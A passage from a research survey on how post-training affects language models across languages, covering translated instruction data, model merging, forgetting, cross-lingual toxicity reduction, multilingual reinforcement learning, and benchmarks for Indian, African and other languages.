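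Models tuned further on directly translated data followed instructions less well than models with no further tuning, but their answers resembled the reference answers more closely. A developer who measured only that resemblance would have concluded that the translations helped.

The three datasets contain roughly the same amount of text in each language, so differences in quantity cannot explain the results. Having valid tasks seems to matter a great deal, although Gemma's rewriting may also have made the language more natural. The four models had already gone through instruction tuning, possibly with some of these languages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding an unseen language. The full method raised Tiny Aya's accuracy by 7.8 points and Llama 3.2's by only about half a point.

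Writing answers directly in the target language may work at least as well. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in Bactrian-X, which shares 20 languages with EuroAlpaca. On those languages, models tuned on Bactrian-X reached 40.1% and those tuned on EuroAlpaca 38.5%. Sant and colleagues suggest that the directly written answers explain the difference, but the datasets differ in other respects too.

### Plain text first, then instructions

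*BYOL* adds both plain text and instructions. It continues pretraining Google's Gemma 3 on about 433 million tokens, split equally between real Chichewa text, English text and English text machine-translated into Chichewa. GPT-5 models first rewrite the real Chichewa text to remove noise. *BYOL* then instruction-tunes the model on about 370,000 Chichewa examples, nearly all of them machine-translated, and a similar number in English. It repeats the process for Māori, with 745 million tokens of pretraining text.

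The resulting model had learned Chichewa but lost accuracy in many other languages. Its safety training suffered too. On ToxiGen, an English toxicity test, the score of the 4-billion-parameter version fell from 81.5 to 42.5. To repair the damage, the authors merged it with Google's own chat version of Gemma:

$$M = G + \alpha\,(G_{\text{chat}} - G) + \beta\,(E - G)$$

Here G stands for the parameters of the base model, G_chat for those of Google's chat model and E for those of the Chichewa model. Each difference in brackets is the change that one kind of training made to the parameters. For Chichewa, α was 0.4 and β was 0.6, so the result is a weighted average of the two tuned models. Merging needs no further training. It restored accuracy in nearly all the other languages and brought the ToxiGen score back to 77.6.

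After merging, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.9 on the Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9 for the original chat model and 49.9 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In Māori, the average rose from 37.0 to 48.4. Most of the tests were machine-translated.

Much of the gain came from further pretraining, which raised the base model's Chichewa average from 40.0 to 51.8 before any instruction tuning. Unedited Chichewa web text alone raised it to 48.8, about three quarters of that increase. For these tests, Gemma evidently needed more plain Chichewa text. But most of the tests require choosing between options or translating, so they would barely measure any improvement in instruction following.

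### A new language without new instructions

In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) used no instructions in the new language. They continued pretraining the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, with a little English to prevent forgetting, then merged the result with Meta's chat version by averaging their weights. They made separate models for Galician, Catalan and Spanish in the same way. Pretraining took 32 machines with four graphics processors each, but a community has to do it only once for each base model. When a better chat version of that model appears, merging can add the language to it with almost no further computation.

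These are the scores of the original chat model and of the model merged for each language:

| Language | General tests, original | General tests, merged | IFEval, original | IFEval, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 49.3 | 58.4 | 40.2 | 40.0 |
| Galician | 60.1 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 47.9 |
| Catalan | 61.6 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 47.0 |
| Spanish | 68.2 | 68.9 | 63.8 | 50.1 |

The merged models did better on knowledge and translation, but followed instructions no better in Basque and worse in the other three languages. Losses on the general tests in other languages were mostly small, and the Basque model gained a point in English. The largest loss was in Basque, where the model merged for Spanish fell from 49.3 to 40.5.

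Averaging could hide any benefit that knowing Basque has for following Basque instructions, because it also dilutes the changes that instruction tuning made to the chat model. Valero and colleagues tried other ways of merging, including task arithmetic, which uses the formula above without requiring the weights to add up to 1. With Llama, task arithmetic raised the Basque IFEval score to 50.7 but lowered the Galician score to 35.0. With Qwen 3 8B, it matched or slightly beat the original chat model in all four languages.

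Training on more Basque text can improve how well a model follows Basque instructions, even without any new Basque instructions, provided the merge does not damage what the model had already learned. No method was best throughout, and using the same test to choose a method and measure its benefit would overstate that benefit. The scoring also left out constraints on the answer's language, so a Spanish reply to a Basque request could still pass.

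The main alternative is to train on text and instructions together. An earlier Basque version of Llama 3.1, trained this way, scored 61.8 on the general tests and 46.8 on IFEval, both higher than the averaged model's scores. But its Galician IFEval score was 48.4, ten points below the original chat model's.

### Which ingredient is missing

Whether plain text or instruction examples help more seems to depend on how much of the language the model already knows. For Chichewa, plain text accounted for most of the measured gain. The European languages in EuroAlpaca gained from better instructions without separate pretraining, though the gains varied widely between models. Zarma doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because instruction examples also taught Llama a good deal of the language. No experiment has given the same model equal amounts of plain text and instructions in one language, so these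 results don't show which is the better use of a fixed budget.

*BYOL* considers direct training infeasible for languages with fewer than about 5 million words of text online, such as Inuktitut, which is spoken in northern Canada. The paper instead trained a translation system on parliamentary records, news articles and children's books, and used it to translate Inuktitut exam questions into English before giving them to a model. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.6 points and GPT-5's by 11.5. The models could already answer many of these questions in English, and translation gave Inuktitut speakers access to that ability without adding any Inuktitut to the tuning data.

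## How post-training can help or weaken the languages it leaves out

Adding Chichewa to Gemma 3 at first reduced its accuracy in many other languages, and ordinary post-training can have similar side effects. A model may improve less in a language missing from the tuning data than in other languages, or it may get worse. Researchers compare the same model before and after post-training in many languages to find out which happens.

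### Grammar before and after post-training

Chen and Jumelet made this comparison for six families of open models with MultiBLiMP, a test of 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs in a single word form, such as "the system acts" and "the system act". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

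The table averages results across the largest model in each family and groups languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl. The last two columns are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Tier | Base models | Post-trained models | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low/Zero | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |
| Mid | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| High | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
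| Super High | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |

In percentage points, the languages with the least text lost the least. But the base models were only 15 points above chance in those languages, compared with 48 points in the top tier. The last column takes this into account:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{base} - \text{post-trained}}{\text{base} - 50}$$

On this measure the lowest tier lost the most, because 2.8 points is a large part of 15.

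The average hides big differences between families. These are the shares lost in the lowest and highest tiers, calculated the same way:

| Model | Low/Zero | Super High |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 40% | 14% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 30% | 7% |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 13% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion | 4% | 2% |
| Tiny Aya, 3.35 billion | 2% | 9% |

Without the two Gemma models, the average shares would be 7% and 5%, so most of the disadvantage of low-resource languages comes from one developer's models. Tiny Aya shows the opposite pattern. The figures for the lowest tier also depend on the method. Chen and Jumelet calculate the share for each language separately and leave out languages in which the base model did no better than chance. By this method, Gemma 3's loss in the lowest tier is 21% instead of 30%.

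They also looked at individual sentence pairs. Gemma 4 lost 14.5% of all pairs through post-training and gained 2.9%. In every family, among pairs the base model had been equally confident about, the odds of a loss were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the highest. Luck probably explains part of this gap. In a language that a model hardly knows, many of its right answers are lucky guesses, and almost any change to the model will turn some of them into wrong ones. Tiny Aya fits this explanation, because its accuracy in the lowest tier barely changed, so its gains there must have nearly offset its losses.

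The tuning languages are undisclosed, so the tiers serve as a proxy for which languages were left out, on the assumption that languages with little web text also had few tuning examples. The scoring method may also exaggerate the losses. Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain sentences, but for the post-trained models they put the same sentences inside a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Gemma 4's accuracy fell by 9.5 points on this test. When the model was asked which of two sentences was grammatical, its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, from 84.4% to 82.3%, so much of its knowledge of grammar had evidently survived.

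### How much tuning causes forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) looked for its causes by fine-tuning models with 0.2 to 8 billion parameters to translate between English and a few other languages.

Forgetting depended heavily on the amount of tuning data relative to the size of the model. In one series, the data paired English with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog, and Indonesian was the unseen language. With 12,000 sentences for each language pair, scores hardly changed. With 120,000, translation into Indonesian began to get worse, and with 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Forgetting was milder in larger models. The effect of data size may help explain why, in the experiment by Chen, Ji and colleagues, a small multilingual sample gave better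 results in Bengali and Norwegian than a set nine times as large. LoRA did not clearly reduce forgetting, although it leaves the original weights unchanged.

How the tuning examples named the target language also made a difference. Liu and Niehues tuned a small Qwen2.5 model in two ways, naming the language either in an ordinary instruction or with a special code. Before tuning, the model's translations from English into Indonesian scored 71.6 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Tuning raised the score to 80.9 with instructions but only to 72.1 with codes. The code for Indonesian never appeared in the tuning data, so the model could not learn what it meant, whereas it already knew the words in an instruction to translate into Indonesian. Indonesian is also very close to Malay, which was in the data, so a more distant language might not gain as much.

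Tuning can weaken even the languages in its data. In another experiment, Liu and Niehues tuned Llama 3 on translation examples that all paired English with Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese. The model learned from these examples to respond to German input with English output. Before tuning, it used the right language for 85% of translations between two of the five languages, such as German to Czech. After tuning, it did so for only 22%. The figure was 82% when the instructions were in the target language instead of English, so the model had not forgotten how to write Czech. Translations from English into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian, which were not in the data, improved from 71.8 to 79.6 on COMET.

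### Imitating answers and comparing them

Tuning on much less data can still make a chat model less accurate if the model learns to imitate answers it would not have written itself. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) further tuned EuroLLM, a chat model with 9 billion parameters, on 20,000 English examples and their translations into six other European languages. It compared this with two methods that use the model's own answers. EuroLLM wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, scored them. One method trained EuroLLM to imitate its highest-scoring answer. The other, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

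For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the model assigned to it before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If a translation mistake in the prompt makes both answers slightly worse, the comparison can still be useful.

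These are the changes in average score, in points, in three languages that were not in the data:

| Training method | Norwegian | Portuguese | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the dataset's answers | −5.7 | −8.2 | −5.2 |
| Imitating the model's own best answers | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| DPO on the model's own answers | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

DPO's gains are tiny, but it avoided the losses. The comparison between the first and last rows is not quite fair, because imitation used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO. But the learning rate was probably not the main problem, since imitating EuroLLM's own answers did almost no harm (middle row). When EuroLLM imitated the best answers of a different model, Tiny Aya, it lost 3 to 10 points in the seven languages of the tuning data.

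Imitating the dataset's answers also lowered EuroLLM's scores by 4 to 10 points in those seven languages, so the three left-out languages did not do noticeably worse. However, all three use Latin script and have close relatives in the data. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) reports smaller losses from supervised fine-tuning. In languages missing from the fine-tuning data, tuned models scored 0.3 to 2.3 points below the original model in seven of eight comparisons.

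These losses are consistent with the earlier experiments in which unseen languages improved, because most of those experiments started from base models, which had a lot to learn about following instructions. EuroLLM could already follow instructions, so more examples could help it less and harm it more.

### Less toxic answers in other languages

DPO on English examples can also change how a model behaves in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that tend to provoke toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic:

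| Model | Before | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

To explain this, Li and colleagues searched mGPT for neurons that promoted toxic words. They found 36 that were active on the provocative prompts, and some of these promoted words with similar meanings in several languages. When they suppressed these neurons directly, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO in English also reduced the neurons' activity in all the languages, so it had changed a part of the model that other languages use too.

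The effect was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. The size of the effect correlated at 0.73 with how well the researchers could match sentences to their English translations by comparing the model's internal representations. All six models wrote less fluently afterwards, according to an automatic measure.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the test with newer chat models. DPO in English again reduced toxicity in other languages, while supervised fine-tuning on non-toxic English text increased it. The correlation with matching translations reappeared only in Gemma 2. The amount of web text in a language was a better predictor, with moderate correlations in every model except the two Aya models.

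The improvement came with drawbacks, as Llama 3.1 answered in the wrong language more often and the Aya models became less fluent. The Aya models did not switch language more often, so switching cannot explain why their answers became less toxic. Neither study could measure toxicity in low-resource languages, because the scoring software doesn't support them.

Supervised fine-tuning also gave erratic results in a third study, *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tuned models on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time. With Aya Expanse, Spanish sentences lowered the average toxicity score across seven languages from 23 to about 13, while English sentences raised it to 25 and Hindi sentences to about 33. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to script and the amount of pretraining text. But the Hindi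 sentences made the model more toxic even in Hindi, which poor transfer between languages cannot explain. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that safety training carries over unevenly between languages.

### Reinforcement learning in eleven languages

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy on reasoning tasks than supervised fine-tuning and carried over better to other languages. The paper also found that training on non-English problems worked better than training on English ones.

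Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, tested this on a larger scale with nine Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on each of 11 languages separately and on all 11 together, and kept Italian, Korean and Portuguese out of training. A program generated the training puzzles from templates, in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. The model attempted each puzzle eight times. Correct answers earned a reward, with a bonus for reasoning in a chosen language, and training made the more successful attempts more likely.

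Training in English alone raised accuracy by 25.9 points in English and by nearly as much in two languages it left out, Italian (22.1 points) and Korean (23.5 points). Training on all 11 languages raised accuracy a little more in those two, by 24.2 points in Italian and 26.6 in Korean.

The benefit of including a language depended on the test. These are the average gains in points when the bonus was for reasoning in English:

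| Test language | Familiar puzzle types, trained in English | Familiar types, trained in the test language | New types, trained in English | New types, trained in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

On puzzle types from the training data, training in English produced only 54% of the Swahili gain that training in Swahili did. On new types, it produced 80%. Each puzzle type follows a template with fixed wording, so a model trained in Swahili also learns that wording in Swahili. Much of its advantage on familiar types may come from this rather than from better reasoning in Swahili.

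Some models got worse at tasks they were not trained on. On hard mathematics, the chat versions of Qwen 3 lost 12 to 16 points on average in the language of training and 14 to 21 in other languages. The base versions gained 7 to 17 points, which again suggests that chat models have more to lose. Training on English problems avoided most of the damage, while training on all 11 languages did so less reliably. Training on Swahili or Telugu also made the Qwen 3 chat models much worse at new puzzles with English content, except in the language of training. Dobler and colleagues ran each setting once and used the same training recipe throughout, so a better recipe might prevent some of these losses.

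### Which language a model reasons in

If the reward depends only on the answer, a model's written reasoning can drift into English, though users may want to read it in their own language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on school mathematics problems in Ukrainian. The model's accuracy rose by 17 points to 71%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its output fell from 83% to 0.3%. The model sometimes reasoned in English, and training reinforced those attempts because they succeeded more often. A reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented almost all of the drift but reduced the gain in accuracy.

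Dobler and colleagues gave some of their models a similar reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt. Models trained in one language reasoned in it 95% of the time when the prompt was in that language. When the prompt was in an unseen language, they reasoned in the training language 51% of the time, in the prompt's language 35% of the time and in English 9% of the time. A model trained in Japanese might work through an Italian puzzle in Japanese.

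The reward cannot prevent this if all the training prompts are in one language, such as Japanese. "Reason in the language of the prompt" and "reason in Japanese" then lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so the model can learn either rule. With prompts in several languages, the two rules lead to different behaviour, and models trained on all 11 languages consistently reasoned in the language of the prompt, even in Italian, Korean and Portuguese. Reasoning in the user's language instead of English lowered accuracy in the training languages by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The drop was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or German.

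## How current models perform across languages

Developers of chat models list the languages a model supports but seldom say which ones were in its instruction-tuning data. Scores for 2026 models can therefore show how well a model works for speakers of Odia or Amharic, but rarely whether a score is low because the language was left out of fine-tuning.

### What the language lists count

The figures that developers publish refer to different things, as descriptions collected by Chen and Jumelet show:

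| Model | Languages | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | official support, although the training text covers more |
| Tiny Aya | over 70 | pretraining text |
| Qwen 3 | 119, including dialects | pretraining text |
| Gemma 3 | over 140 | the training mixture |
| Qwen 3.5 | 201, including dialects | languages the model "supports" |

None of these figures separately counts the languages used in fine-tuning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discloses less. In describing the training data, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, but does not list languages.

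A longer list of supported languages doesn't guarantee a better model for rare languages. On Chen and Jumelet's grammar test, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 65.0% in the languages with the least web text. Qwen 3 with 30 billion parameters scored 63.3%, although its list is almost 15 times as long. Llama was also slightly ahead in the tier with the next least web text, which includes Gujarati and Welsh.

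### Fourteen Indian languages

Jayakumar and colleagues published IndicIFEval in February 2026, with about 800 prompts per language in two parts. One part adapts the English IFEval prompts, whose constraints a program can check. The researchers translated these prompts and replaced some references, for example changing the president of the USA to the prime minister of India. To compare results across languages, they used only the 321 prompts that native speakers had approved in all 14 languages.

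These are the percentages of prompts for which a model met every constraint:

| Model | English | Average of 14 | Hindi | Urdu | Sanskrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 87.5 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 79.8 | 88.8 | 81.3 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 88.2 | 76.1 | 85.0 | 77.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 87.2 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 64.8 |
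| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 91.6 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| Aya Expanse, 32 billion | 77.3 | 38.8 | 70.4 | 57.6 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.6 | 38.2 | 53.6 | 49.2 | 32.4 |

With 321 prompts, the margin of error for one language is about 3 points for the best models and 5 for the weaker ones, so GPT-5's 2-point deficit in Hindi could be noise. But chance cannot explain why all 22 models that Jayakumar and colleagues tested scored lower in each of the 14 languages than in English.

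Aya Expanse comes closest to allowing a comparison of included and left-out languages. Cohere designed it for 23 languages, of which only Hindi is among these 14. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 70.4% in Hindi and averaged 34.6% in the 12 languages other than Hindi and Urdu, while the Qwen 3 model of the same size scored 78.5% and 72.1%. Aya Expanse's low scores seem to result from limited language coverage, probably in pretraining as well as in tuning, although Jayakumar and colleagues describe them as a failure to transfer instruction following despite the model's multilingual focus.

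Aya Expanse's score of 57.6% in Urdu suggests that some of the skill carried over. Urdu shares much of its grammar and everyday vocabulary with Hindi, and is written in a form of the script used for Arabic and Persian, both among the 23 languages. A shared script alone did not help. Marathi, Nepali and Sanskrit use the same script as Hindi, yet the model scored between 30% and 38% in them, lower than in Bengali (42.7%) and Tamil (41.4%), which use other scripts.

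### Which constraints fail

Models were best at following format constraints, such as writing a set number of bullet points. They were good at avoiding a forbidden word but much worse at including a required one, especially when they had to use it an exact number of times.

The hardest requests in Hindi were those about capital letters, which require an answer in English. Averaged over the open models, accuracy on these requests was 28 points lower with Hindi prompts than with English ones, compared with 11 to 16 points lower for other kinds of constraint. Some models answered in Hindi, and others switched to English but didn't follow the rule about capitals. The overall scores therefore measure both following instructions in Hindi and switching to English when needed, so someone who wants Hindi answers to Hindi questions may see a smaller gap than the table suggests.

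The checks can also penalise helpful behaviour. When an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, Gemma 3 models often added a translation in brackets, which the checks counted as a violation. The models did this less often when the prompt was in an Indian language, and scored higher on those prompts.

### Prompts based on Indian texts

For the other part of IndicIFEval, Jayakumar and colleagues looked for native passages that already met a constraint, such as having exactly five sentences or using a keyword twice. Gemini 2.5 then used each passage to write a request with the same constraint. This avoids keywords that would be unnatural in the language. The prompts differ between languages and have no English version, so they cannot measure a performance gap between languages.

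The models rank very differently on prompts based on Indian material than on translated prompts. On the Indian material, GPT-5 averaged 75.9%, but Gemini 3 Pro fell to 62.6%, slightly behind the small Llama 3.1 model (64.1%), which it had beaten by 52 points on the translated prompts. Jayakumar and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The prompts based on Indian material use only six kinds of constraint, all about keywords or counts. One possible explanation is that stronger models write longer answers, which more easily break an exact count. Whatever the cause, a model's rank on the translated prompts is a weak guide to how it will handle requests based on Indian material.

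### Size, post-training and reasoning

On the translated prompts, larger models lost less by every measure, unlike in some of the earlier comparisons of finished models. These are the results for Gemma 3:

| Parameters | English | Average of 14 | Gap in points | Share of English score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 65.1 | 26.1 | 39.0 | 40% |
| 4 billion | 81.9 | 60.1 | 21.8 | 73% |
| 12 billion | 86.0 | 73.6 | 12.4 | 86% |
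| 27 billion | 88.2 | 76.1 | 12.1 | 86% |

Increasing model size brought little further benefit beyond 12 billion parameters. Similarly, Qwen 3 gained less than 2 points on average between 14 and 32 billion.

Between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, the average score in the Indian languages rose from 60.6% to 72.0%, while the English score rose only from 88.5% to 91.6%. In Gujarati, which is not one of Llama's official languages, the score rose by almost 18 points. Meta mainly changed post-training between the two versions, so better post-training probably explains most of the gain. The scores are not enough to tell whether Meta added examples in Indian languages or improved post-training in other ways.

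Reasoning before answering also helped Qwen 3, the only model family on which Jayakumar and colleagues tested its effect. Turning on the models' optional written reasoning stage raised accuracy by about 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap with English at nearly every size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, hardly benefited.

### Tests for other regions

A few tests of this kind cover Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-HELM* (2025), a set of benchmarks for the region, includes a version of IFEval in Filipino, Indonesian, Thai, Tamil and Vietnamese. It uses prompts translated by hand with native speakers and leaves out those that make no sense in the region's scripts. It multiplies a model's accuracy by the share of its answers that are in the right language.

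That penalty is approximate. If 80 of 100 answers meet their constraints and 75 are in the right language, the score is 60%. The number that do both could be from 55 to 75, depending on how many of the answers in the wrong language also break their constraints.

Thai also has a harder test. IFBench is an English benchmark with less familiar constraints, meant to detect models that have only learned to handle IFEval's constraints. *OpenJAI-v1.0* (2025), which presents an open Thai model, adapts IFBench into 180 Thai prompts. According to *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), recent benchmarks for Southeast Asia mostly leave out Burmese or use machine-translated data.

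The best-known tests for African languages don't measure instruction following. AfroBench covers 64 languages with 15 general language tasks, and its results show a clear performance gap that Shikwambane (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?*, attributes to uneven data. Jayakumar and colleagues mention one test of checkable instructions that includes Yoruba, alongside French, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses IFBench to measure precise instruction following, but its 300 prompts are in English, so a model could pass without being able to follow requests in Wolof.

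Tests of instruction following in Indigenous American languages seem even rarer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the signatories of the February 2026 New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

### Using websites in Amharic, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu

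By 2026 many people were using models as agents that carry out tasks, such as booking a ticket. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on six purpose-built websites: a shop, a discussion forum, a used-car market, a railway booking site, an airline and a government portal. Each site exists in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. There are 600 tasks in each language, or 3,000 in all, and 150 of the 600 require the model to recognise something in a picture.

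All five versions of a site run on the same code and start from the same records, so a task has the same solution in every language. Claude Fable 5.1 helped translate the sites, and native speakers reviewed the translations. At each step, the model receives the text of a page with numbered links and forms. It can open a page, follow a link, submit a form or stop and give an answer. A program then checks the answer or the state of the website's database. Some tasks are impossible, and the model succeeds on these only if it reports that they are impossible.

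Monjur and colleagues published the English success rates and the differences from them. The rates for the other languages below follow from those figures and cover the 450 tasks without pictures:

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
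| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 52.9% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 45.1% | 36.4% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40.9% | 29.3% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 12.7% | 12.7% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Gemini's success rate was lower in Hindi than in English, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Its 7-point drop in Amharic is too large to be chance, though it still kept 92% of its English success rate there, while Llama kept 16%. The smallest Gemma model lost fewer points in Amharic than Gemini did because its English success rate was already so low. Newer models are not always better, since GPT-6 Luna completed fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Luna in every language except Amharic, where the two tied.

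In one case, an agent asked in English to buy a product within a price limit searched for it, set the price filter and chose a suitable item. When asked in Bengali, it searched correctly but failed the task because it skipped the filter and chose an item outside the limit.

None of the eight models was its developer's strongest, and Monjur and colleagues ran all of them at their lowest reasoning setting. Reasoning narrowed the gap for Qwen 3 on IndicIFEval, so the differences between languages may be smaller for the best models at their highest reasoning settings.

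Monjur and colleagues also added a cookie notice and an advertisement that the model had to dismiss. Gemini's success rate fell from around 80% to below 20% in all five languages, including English, and GPT-6 Luna then performed best. Pop-ups like these are common on real websites, and they affected Gemini's success rate far more than the language did.

### A little extra training on web tasks

To see whether training helps, Monjur and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 15 of the 75 text tasks from each website, in all five languages, for a total of 450 tasks. They used LoRA and reinforcement learning. For each page, the model proposed eight actions and earned a reward for any that had the same effect as the step in a reference solution. They tested on the other 60 tasks per site.

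Success rates rose by around 5% overall, and by more in the four other languages than in English. Monjur and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned something about the languages as well as about using websites. That is plausible, but every test language was in the training data and the test used the same six sites, so the models may mainly have learned what the buttons and menus on those sites are called in Bengali or Amharic. Training in English alone, or testing on a new site, would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also doesn't show how well the models would perform in languages left out of the training.

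### Where the leading models match their English scores

For its newest models, Anthropic publishes results language by language. The table in Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of its documentation from November 2026, uses Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. The last two columns come from an earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* and refer to models from 2025:

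| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 52.7% |

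Fable 5.2, the strongest of these models, scores within 1% of its English result in 13 of the 14 other languages in Anthropic's full table and within 2% in Yoruba, which is in practice parity on this test. The results exclude unanswered questions and those blocked by safety filters, up to 1.7% of the total, so differences of less than a point mean little. Haiku 5.5, the smallest and cheapest model, still scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English. Older models were tested on a different translation, so comparisons over time are approximate, but the change in translation could hardly explain why Haiku's Yoruba score rose from 53% to 87% of its English score.

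The percentages overstate how well weak models perform, because guessing among four options is correct 25% of the time. A model that scores 90% in English would keep 28% of that score by guessing in a language it did not know at all.

The table also covers only 15 of the test's 42 languages. For the full set, Anthropic's system card gives an average of 94.0% correct for Fable 5.1. An average can hide bad results in a few languages. A model that scored 95% in 40 languages and 74% in the other two would also average 94.0%. Neither document gives separate scores for Igbo and Chichewa, which are both in the test.

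In 2025, OpenAI published GPT-5's results on a similar knowledge test in 13 languages. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* compares them with those of OpenAI's earlier model o3. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly higher than o3 in eight languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly lower in five, including French and German. The comparison doesn't measure how far GPT-5's scores in these languages are from its English score.

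Knowledge tests only require choosing between options, and Anthropic ran its models at the highest reasoning setting. Parity is less common on tasks where the model has to write or act. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro met the constraints in IndicIFEval's translated prompts 5 or 6 points less often in Indian languages than in English. The light models tested on Monjur and colleagues' websites lost 7 to 17 points in Amharic. Anthropic's table doesn't cover instruction following, so Fable 5.2's near-parity in Yoruba may not extend to writing a letter or filling in a form.

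### Who is affected

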